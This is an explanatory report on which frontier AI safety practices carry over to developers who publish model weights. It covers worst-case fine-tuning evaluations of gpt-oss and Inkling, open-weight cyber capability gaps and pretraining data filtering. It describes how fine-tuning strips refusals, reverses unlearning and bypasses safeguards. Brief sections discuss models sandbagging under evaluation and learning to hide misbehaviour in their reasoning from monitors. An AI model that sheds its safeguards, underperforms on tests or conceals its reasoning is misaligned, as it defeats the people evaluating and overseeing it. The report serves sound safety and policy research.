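# Which frontier safety practices transfer to developers who release model weights

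## What safety practices assume about control of the model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. The weights start out random. In training, a program feeds the model large amounts of text, measures how badly it predicts each next fragment, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of fragments, the weights encode what the model has learned about subjects such as grammar, chemistry and programming, though nobody can read that knowledge directly from the numbers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion weights, which are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with those files, enough hardware and some free software has a working copy of the model.

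Developers offer models to the public in two ways. With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's, and people use the model through a website or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Each request passes through a point that the developer operates, where it can check who is asking, block an answer, keep a log, or quickly replace the model with another version. Measures that depend on this point are developer-side controls. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, usually on a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, and anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer takes no part in how people then use or modify the model, and mostly does not learn of it.

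Many people use even open-weight models through a hosted service, because large models need expensive hardware. The company running the service can choose to filter and log requests, but it cannot make anyone use the service. Open-weight models can also fall short of the standard definition of open source AI, which asks for an account of the training data. Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included such an account. Outsiders can study the weights of these models without knowing what data they were trained on.

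Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples after the main training has finished. A hospital might fine-tune a model on radiology reports so that it writes in the right format. Developers also fine-tune for safety, training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it learns to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, explains in its report on safeguards that current methods of this kind change a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities. Further fine-tuning can therefore undo the refusals quickly, sometimes with only dozens of harmful examples. Tampering is the broader term for changing a model's weights, or the intermediate values it computes, to alter its behaviour or remove its safeguards.

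### The practices in developers' frameworks

In September 2023, AI companies began to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that set out how a developer tests its models for severe risks and how it responds to bad results. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that existed at the end of 2025. All twelve companies commit to safeguards on deployed models and to some form of accountability. Eleven commit to protecting the weights from theft, nine commit to capability thresholds, and only seven commit to tests that draw out a model's full ability.

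In most of the frameworks, the developer names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, and promises to strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back if the model reaches it. OpenAI, for instance, sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, and promises not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Such a promise is only as good as the safeguards are after deployment. Each of the usual practices also works only if the developer can do something specific.

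| Practice | What the developer does | What it must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Tests whether the model could materially help with severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack | It must test a version at least as capable as the one people will end up using. |
| Capability threshold | Fixes in advance the result that triggers stronger safeguards or stops a release | It must still be free to hold the model back when the result comes in. |
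| Deployment safeguards | Trains the model to refuse and screens its inputs and outputs | It must keep the safeguards attached to the model wherever people use it. |
| Access control | Verifies users and reserves some capabilities for some of them | It must decide who gets in, and be able to shut an account. |
| Weight security | Guards the files against theft | It must hold, or trust the holder of, every copy. |
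| Monitoring | Looks for misuse in the traffic | It must see requests and answers. |
| Incident response | Patches, restricts or withdraws a model that turns out to be harmful | It must reach every running copy with the change. |
| Accountability | Has boards or outside reviewers check that it follows its own policy | It must keep records and open them to people who can object. |

METR counts access control among the deployment safeguards and has no separate heading for incident response. Closed-weight developers rely on both practices. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that these developers can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses are found, control who has access, and withdraw a model altogether.

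Most of the companies that make the leading open-weight models are not among the twelve companies on METR's list. The list includes Meta, OpenAI and Amazon, which have all released weights as well as running services, but not the Chinese developers Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Some open-weight developers do publish reports on their own testing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, found that safety practices differ widely between developers and between jurisdictions, and that there is no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

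### Before release, in the weights, or at the service

Safety practices written for closed-weight models can be grouped by where they act: before release, inside the weights, or at a service the developer runs. This is more useful than grouping them by whether they still work after the weights are published, because they don't divide neatly that way.

A developer testing whether a new model can break into a computer network runs the test on its own machines some weeks before launch and uses the result to decide what to do. It can do this whether or not it later publishes the weights, though publishing them may change what it ought to test.

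Refusal training changes a model's weights, so it carries over to downloaded copies. If a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help with nerve agents, a downloaded copy will also refuse them unless someone trains it not to.

A content filter is usually a separate program, often a smaller model (a guard model), that runs on the developer's server, reads each request and answer, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Someone who downloads the weights does not get the filter, because it isn't part of the file. A developer can publish its filter alongside the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think this is well worth doing, but they note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can easily switch the filter off.

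The three cases differ in who has to act. The test needs no further effort from anyone, the refusals remain unless an attacker removes them, and the filter stays only if the user acts to keep it. In that sense, only controls at the service disappear by default, because they stay on the developer's machines. A company that hosts the model for customers may restore them for its own traffic, but AISI notes that no one can apply monitoring, filters and user bans universally once the weights are public.

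The Frontier Model Forum sorts its members' safeguards into five families, four of which fit this scheme. Limiting what a model knows and training how it behaves both work on the weights, while detecting misuse and controlling access work mainly at the service. The fifth family is help for outsiders who defend against misuse, such as shared information and early warnings, and does not touch the model. The Forum says that methods for limiting a model's knowledge are still uncertain, so developers rely more on measures applied after deployment, which they can implement and assess more reliably. That is sensible for a closed-weight developer, but it also means that much of the industry's practical experience is with safeguards that do not come with downloaded weights. The Forum acknowledges that open-weight providers "may have different practices".

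### Modified, unobserved and beyond recall

According to Casper and colleagues, the difficulty is that people can modify published weights arbitrarily, use them without oversight, and spread them irreversibly.

People already routinely modify open-weight models. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, and researchers have also found variants built for malicious tasks. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its refusals as a side effect. Closed-weight models are vulnerable too, and some of the experiments behind these findings used fine-tuning services, in which a customer supplies examples and the developer trains a private version. But a developer that runs such a service receives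 the examples and can refuse to train on them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that protections built into the weights can at best make this laborious.

Releasing a model's weights limits what anyone can learn about its use, as well as the developer's control over it. A company that serves a model can ask customers who they are, look for suspicious patterns and enforce its terms of use. It also accumulates a record of what people do with the model. Nobody has such a record for weights running on private machines, so researchers struggle to determine how far an open model has spread, what good or harm it has done, and where an intervention would help. It may also be hard to establish who introduced a fault when one group alters a model, a second merges it with another, and a third redistributes the result from a different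 country.

A developer can withdraw a faulty model that it hosts, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It also released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but the copies they had already downloaded would have kept working as before. Withdrawing a model from the main hosting platforms makes it harder to find, which helps limit casual misuse but does little to stop someone who already has the file.

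### What openness gives in return

The access that defeats developer-side controls also produces the benefits of releasing weights. Anyone can inspect the model without the developer's permission. Safety researchers need the weights for work that an API does not allow, such as tracing which internal computations lead to a given answer. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent groups study a model close to the frontier, and AISI says that some of its research on model transparency depends on open weights.

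An organisation can also run an open-weight model inside its own network, so that no data goes back to the provider and the provider cannot alter or retire the model. This is an advantage for defence against hackers, since a company may be unwilling to send an outside firm the logs that show where it is vulnerable. Writing for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) severely criticise Z.ai's safeguards but still say that the model's hacking skills can help the people who secure systems.

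If a few companies run all the capable models, they also have the power to decide who may use them, for what and at what price. Mozilla gives examples of people such a market would be unlikely to serve: a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Microsoft, which has a commercial stake in the question, argues that open weights support competition and give users more control over the technology they rely on.

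Nobody has a common unit for comparing these gains with the risk of misuse. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, observes that people facing this uncertainty tend to fall back on the issue they already cared about most, whether that is research, security or the distribution of power.

### How far open models trail

Open models are months behind closed ones. Casper and colleagues used a figure of six to twelve months, which newer measurements have superseded. If the gap were years, most of this would matter little in practice, because dangerous capabilities would appear first in closed models and the rest of the world would have years to adapt.

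The most careful public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyberattack skills is AISI's from July 2026, which puts the gap at four to seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. For the new estimate, it took two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice level to work for experts with ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 matched the best models of four months earlier and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also ran both models on simulated corporate networks. In one of these simulations, "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it.

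AISI says it probably underrated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It trusts the network simulations less than the short tasks, because it has fewer simulations and they include no active defenders. It also warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

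AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack test, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 real browser vulnerabilities, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading closed models did so in about 20 cases.

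Z.ai's GLM-5.3 then came much closer. In September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong abilities to build complete exploits on its own. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, placed it slightly further behind the closed frontier, at six to seven months, using an index that combines several cyber benchmarks. This figure is at the top of AISI's range, but the two groups used different tests and different models, so it does not show that the gap widened over the summer. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

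The gap is smaller for general ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it averaged four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. These figures also don't show the gap steadily narrowing, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024 by the same method. Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The cyber estimates all predate Kimi K3.1 Pro.

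AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, and Anthropic used it that way by giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open-weight model appeared. In Anthropic's simulated tests of that open model, GLM-5.3, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a rival's product, but the British and American institutes had found something similar in Kimi K3, whose safeguards never stopped it from attempting the offensive tasks they set.

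## Dangerous-capability evaluation of a model that others can modify

A developer that plans to publish weights can still test its model for dangerous capabilities first, but the tests need to cover the most capable version that someone else could make from its files. Others might teach the model new skills or connect it to tools that the developer never tried. A closed-weight developer mainly needs to know what customers could get out of the system it will run, with its refusals and filters in place.

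*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the problem in terms of derivatives, the models people make by modifying or combining released weights. A model may pass an evaluation that some of its derivatives would fail, and no mechanism exists for testing derivatives before people use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning, in which testers train the model to cause harm.

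### The most capable version within a budget

A little notation makes the target clearer. Let W be the released weights and m a modification, which could be fine-tuning, merging with another model, or connecting the model to a web browser. Let D be the dangerous capability of the result in some domain, such as biology. The most that an attacker with budget B can reach is then

R(B) = the maximum of D(m(W)) over all modifications m that cost no more than B.

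The budget B covers expertise, data and time as well as money. An attacker with almost no budget runs the model unmodified, and R is whatever clever prompting can get out of it. R never falls as B grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still do everything that an attacker with a smaller one can.

A tester can try only some of the possible modifications and report the highest result, and an untried modification might have scored higher. Apart from random measurement error, every such test therefore gives a lower bound on R(B). The same is true of tests that use prompts alone. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are vastly more possible prompts of 20 tokens, or word fragments, than particles in the known universe. It recommends the safety-engineering principle of testing a system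 under more stress than it should ever meet, as engineers design buildings to bear several times the expected load.

A test result is a lower bound on what an attacker with the tester's budget and skill could achieve. A leading AI company has better training methods than most attackers, so its result may be well above what an amateur could achieve but still below what a government could. This makes a result hard to interpret without a description of the attacker the test is meant to represent.

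### What prompting misses

Most evaluators look for dangerous capabilities by writing prompts. Che and colleagues measured how much this can miss, using models that had undergone unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They saved several versions from each method and added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65. They attacked the models in eleven ways, five of which changed only the prompt and six of which changed the weights or the model's internal activations. They scored the results with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test that stands in for knowledge useful to a weapon-maker and on which guessing scores about 25%.

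The original model scored 70%. After unlearning, the best version from each of the eight methods scored between 24% and 32%, so all eight appeared to have almost no knowledge of the subject. The strongest prompting attacks raised their scores only to between 27% and 39%. After tampering, seven of the eight recovered to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but its training had damaged it so badly that it often had trouble producing fluent text.

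Even with the unlearning method that best balanced removing the knowledge and preserving the model's other abilities, the model's score on the biology test rose from 26% to 28% under the best prompting attack and to 66% under the best tampering attack. An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

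Tampering tests are useful to closed-weight developers too. The models most vulnerable to tampering also tended to be vulnerable to prompting attacks, and fine-tuning usually recovered more capability than the best prompts did. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of how well the model would resist new prompting attacks. The tampering attacks also needed less computation than the leading prompting attacks.

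These experiments used one small model and one multiple-choice subject, so the size of the effect may differ in a frontier model. The direction seems unlikely to reverse, because a tester who can change the weights can still use every prompt.

### Why the gap grows with model size

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. It estimates dangerous capability by multiplying a model's accuracy on the WMDP questions by its compliance, the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. A model that refuses everything therefore scores close to zero even if it is knowledgeable, as does a compliant model that knows nothing.

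The evaluation covered five Llama 3 models ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. But the original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the versions without safeguards answered up to 95%. If the smallest and largest models both complied 95% of the time, their combined scores (accuracy multiplied by compliance) would be about 0.52 and 0.81.

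Most of the intact models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, because the larger ones knew more but were also better at refusing. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter model that complied unusually often even with its safeguards on. A developer that tests only the intact models would get similarly low scores for most of them and miss the growth in capability behind the refusals. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, showed the same widening gap.

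Removing the safeguards harmed a model's other abilities more with some techniques than with others. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, and larger models lost less. A second technique, which needs no training, left the quality almost unchanged.

The combined score is a rough proxy because it measures knowledge with harmless questions and willingness with harmful ones. As Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, it overstates the danger if a model is worse at answering the harmful questions. Both model families also had only ordinary refusal training. Researchers can use *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that runs a common set of tampering attacks against models with different defences, to test whether a sturdier defence would narrow the gap.

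### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI removed the model's safeguards and also tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. The researchers left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the threshold and they thought a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

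OpenAI assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used its own system for training reasoning models. The system relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

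One round of this training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming the model's general abilities. For biology, the researchers then trained the model on specialist questions and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text.

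Wallace and colleagues compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed-weight o3, which the company had already judged below its High threshold. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. The table gives the biology scores in per cent.

| Biology test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning | Best of the other open-weight models | o3 | Expert baseline |
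|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up (Tacit Knowledge) | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 80 |
| Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat (Gryphon Free Response) | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 39.2 | 54 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

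The released model scored zero on the long written answers because it refused all of them. Removing the refusals alone raised the score to 62.5%. Adding the browser raised it to 66.9%, and the extra biology training to 71.5%. On practical knowledge, the browser added about eight points and the extra biology training only 0.3. The researchers had found early on that the model was furthest behind experts at debugging protocols, so they built training data for that skill. The model still scored barely half the expert figure on ProtocolQA.

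The paper is inconsistent about the closest result. Its text puts the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3 on practical knowledge, while its chart shows that model 1.2 points behind. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's account of the release, also ranks o3 first. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

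The training achieved very little in cybersecurity. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. None of the models could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures were general, such as mishandling tools, wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches. The model already had extensive training as an agent, so the researchers weren't surprised that more hacking practice did not fix these failures. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-resourced group could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

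OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests internally, concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either domain. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to what open-weight models could already do in biology, and their findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

### How far the gpt-oss result can be trusted

Wallace and colleagues say that they may have underestimated the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small, their tools were fairly basic, and they did no further pretraining, which might have restored knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task. They did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated those models and, if anything, overstated what gpt-oss added. This makes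 the comparison with other open models fairly safe to rely on, but it does not establish the absolute level of danger. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any obvious jump.

OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method before it was final. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added a new test based on unpublished protocols and included more protocol debugging in the training.

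METR (2025) published its own account of the review, which it conducted under a non-disclosure agreement. The scope was limited to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR marked six of its 17 recommendations as urgent, and it considers that OpenAI implemented five of those six and partly addressed the other.

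The sixth was a request for clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached High capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. The threshold for ProtocolQA was especially important. According to METR, this was the only one of four biology evaluations in which o3 had not already passed the expert baseline, so its result seemed likely to decide how OpenAI classified a model. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 28% on it, against 54% for the experts, but outsiders don't know what score would have led OpenAI to hold the model back.

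### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weight model that accepts text, images and audio, partly so that others could modify it. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the release date as 15 July and lists fine-tuning among the intended uses. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), also from Thinking Machines Lab, explains how the company decided that publication was safe.

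In its internal tests, the company first checked what Inkling knew about weapons and hacking, and whether the model could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. It then tried a broad range of harmful requests, including some in which the model could use tools. The final set of tests paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes, in 17 languages and across text, images and audio. In all of these tests, the results for Inkling and Inkling-Small, a second open-weight model that the company assessed alongside it, were in line with those of other open-weight models.

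Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on model behaviour, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for instance about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for sabotage and for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate.

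Thinking Machines Lab also ran a fine-tuning study to bring out Inkling's worst-case capabilities. On the download page for *Inkling-NVFP4*, a version of the model, the company says it used variants with suppressed refusals to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. It concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

That conclusion depends on which models were already available. OpenAI also measured gpt-oss against a fixed threshold, which it described incompletely, whereas Thinking Machines Lab relied primarily on comparison with other open-weight models. By July 2026, these included much more capable models than the ones OpenAI had used a year earlier, so a developer could pass the same comparison with a more dangerous model.

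Thinking Machines Lab accepts that it is not enough for a model's harmful capabilities to stay below those of the most dangerous open models. It also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customisation or ability to handle images and sound would make a harmful capability easier to use. Unlike Inkling, gpt-oss reads only text. OpenAI noted in *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* that this limits the usefulness of gpt-oss in laboratory work that depends on visual information.

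### How few developers test this way

In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what three leading open-weight developers had published about their testing. Meta said it had assessed weapons risks in its Llama models but published neither its methods nor its results. Alibaba reported a short safety test of Qwen 2.5, apparently with the safeguards intact. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations.

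A later and much larger review found little improvement. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers still rely on evaluation practices made for closed-weight models, which leave out risks specific to open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches to address those risks, and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against the four numbered PE1 to PE4. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

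Inkling came out after the review period. The gpt-oss study had been public since August 2025, so developers had a worked example to follow for most of that period. Few of them have OpenAI's training system or its specialist biology data, but anyone who can train a large model can do the least demanding part of the test, which is to remove the refusals and run the same questions again.

### Capability gains after release

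R(B) can rise after the test even though the weights stay the same. An attacker can do more with the same money as researchers invent better fine-tuning methods, hardware gets cheaper, and programmers write better scaffolds, the software that helps a model plan, use tools and divide up its work. OpenAI says its cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds, because better scaffolds or better ways to draw out the model's abilities could raise them substantially.

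The evidence from the gpt-oss study is mixed. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the model's hacking performance, and none added more than four percentage points. But many of the model's failures involved poor time management and clumsy use of tools, and scaffolds can help with both. They cite earlier work in which scaffolds that tracked progress and passed subtasks to other agents improved results.

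An attacker can also start from the most suitable version that other people have already modified and pay only for the remaining work. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that public repositories host millions of models, a substantial share of which are modified or compressed versions of a fairly small number of original releases. If a biotechnology company spent heavily on retraining gpt-oss for legitimate research and then published the result, someone with a modest budget could download it and benefit from the whole investment. METR mentions a case like this in its review and notes that it fell outside the attacker model that OpenAI had asked it to consider.

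Outsiders keep testing models after release, as Epoch AI did when it found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. An open-weight developer that learns something like this about its own model can only use the finding in later releases. This is a good reason to publish weights only if the model tests somewhat below the developer's capability threshold, although how far below is still largely a guess.

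### Whose budget the test represents

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers too often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague or unstated. Two companies can both report that their models give attackers no serious help, even though one assumed a lone student and the other a funded laboratory. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker under six headings: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time. They would do this before running the tests, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance, which would also make it harder to choose an attacker to suit the results.

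According to MAIAM, removing a model's ordinary refusals costs only a few hundred dollars in computing. An assessment that assumes the model will still refuse is therefore unrealistic for almost any attacker willing to modify it.

It is less clear how much a larger budget would help an attacker. In OpenAI's biology tests, specialist training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points to the scores of a model that already had its refusals removed and a browser to use. This suggests that, for this model and this kind of training, an attacker with millions of dollars would not have got much further than one with far less. The tests did not include large-scale further pretraining, so they don't show what a government could do with it.

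Closed-weight developers also struggle to rule out that their models could help such attackers. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that, even after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer about to publish weights has to settle the same uncertainty before release, because it cannot restrict the model later.

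### When a model recognises the test

A test can also understate a model's capabilities if the model detects that it is being tested. It might refuse more readily than usual or deliberately do badly (sandbagging). Apollo Research's work on Inkling included evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use.

Access to the weights gives testers some protection against a model that underperforms in testing. In a multiple-choice test, they can read the probability the model assigns to each answer and ignore what it writes. Dombrowski and colleagues did this so that refusals would not hide the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning goes further because it rewards good performance, which directly counters any tendency to underperform. This should be most reliable on tasks where success is easy to check, such as capture-the-flag challenges. A long biological plan is harder to grade, so training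 might not correct underperformance there.

### What tests of scheming still tell us

When the concern is misuse, the developer has to consider the most dangerous modified version of the model, because an attacker will look for it. Evaluations for scheming are usually more useful if they test the versions that people commonly run. A company that uses an open-weight model as an office assistant, for example, does not want it to deceive anyone, so it will not search for the modification that makes it most deceptive.

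The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards. A test of the released model is directly informative about anyone who runs the weights unchanged, provided that they use tools and instructions similar to those in the test.

Dombrowski and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a narrow task made models misbehave much more broadly. Low rates of deception in the original model therefore may not hold in a version that someone has adapted for, say, insurance claims. Whoever adapts the model needs to repeat the tests, which is much easier if the original developer has published them.

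Findings about a model's abilities are likely to last longer than findings about its inclinations. Thinking Machines Lab compared Inkling with leading public models on working as an agent, strategic deception and the potential for sabotage, and found it materially below the frontier. Light fine-tuning for customer service probably won't turn a model that cannot carry out a complicated sabotage into one that can. The comparison is also only a lower bound on Inkling's abilities, since a better scaffold could change the result.

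Developers can also make it easier for others to notice bad behaviour. OpenAI chose not to train the gpt-oss models directly on how their written reasoning looked, because its earlier research had found that models trained this way could learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving. It hoped that people running the models could then monitor the reasoning. Someone who fine-tunes gpt-oss to produce only acceptable-looking reasoning could unintentionally undo this, and might then see fewer signs of scheming even though the model schemes just as much.

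## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals gives users access to any dangerous knowledge it has. Pretraining data filtering is meant to keep that knowledge out of the weights. Before pretraining, the main phase of training, the developer searches the collected text for documents on dangerous subjects, such as making viruses more infectious, and removes them. An attacker who downloads the weights can still remove the refusals, but the model should know much less about those subjects.

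### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

An attacker can reverse refusal training or unlearning by undoing a small change to the weights, because the knowledge of virology is still in the model. If that material was filtered out of the training data, the attacker has to teach the model a great many facts.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared suppressing a model's dangerous knowledge with filtering it out of the training data. They took a model trained on ordinary data and suppressed its knowledge of dangerous biology with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. When they then fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to that biology, the suppression quickly stopped working. The new text could not have taught the model the suppressed facts, so the model must have retained them. A model trained on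 filtered data scored no better on dangerous biology after the same fine-tuning than before it.

### How the "Deep Ignorance" filter works

The team started from 24,453 scientific papers that an earlier project had chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge useful to a weapon-maker. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of them and checked that each term suggested biological risk by itself. The team then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The remaining 6,178 terms include "filoviruses" and "viral assembly" but also "bioinformatics".

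A program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the dataset without further checks.

The rest could go to a second filter, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large. The team fine-tuned it on about 198,000 labelled documents to distinguish the dangerous topics from general biology and everything else. They set a very cautious threshold, so the filter rejected a document if it estimated more than a roughly 1% chance that any part contained dangerous content.

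O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, one on unfiltered text and the others on differently filtered versions. Training had two phases: 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens with more science and more worked instructions. The "strong" filter skipped ModernBERT and removed everything the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. The "weak" filter was the same in the first phase but used ModernBERT to check the flagged documents in the second, and removed only 5.0% of documents in that phase. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same amount.

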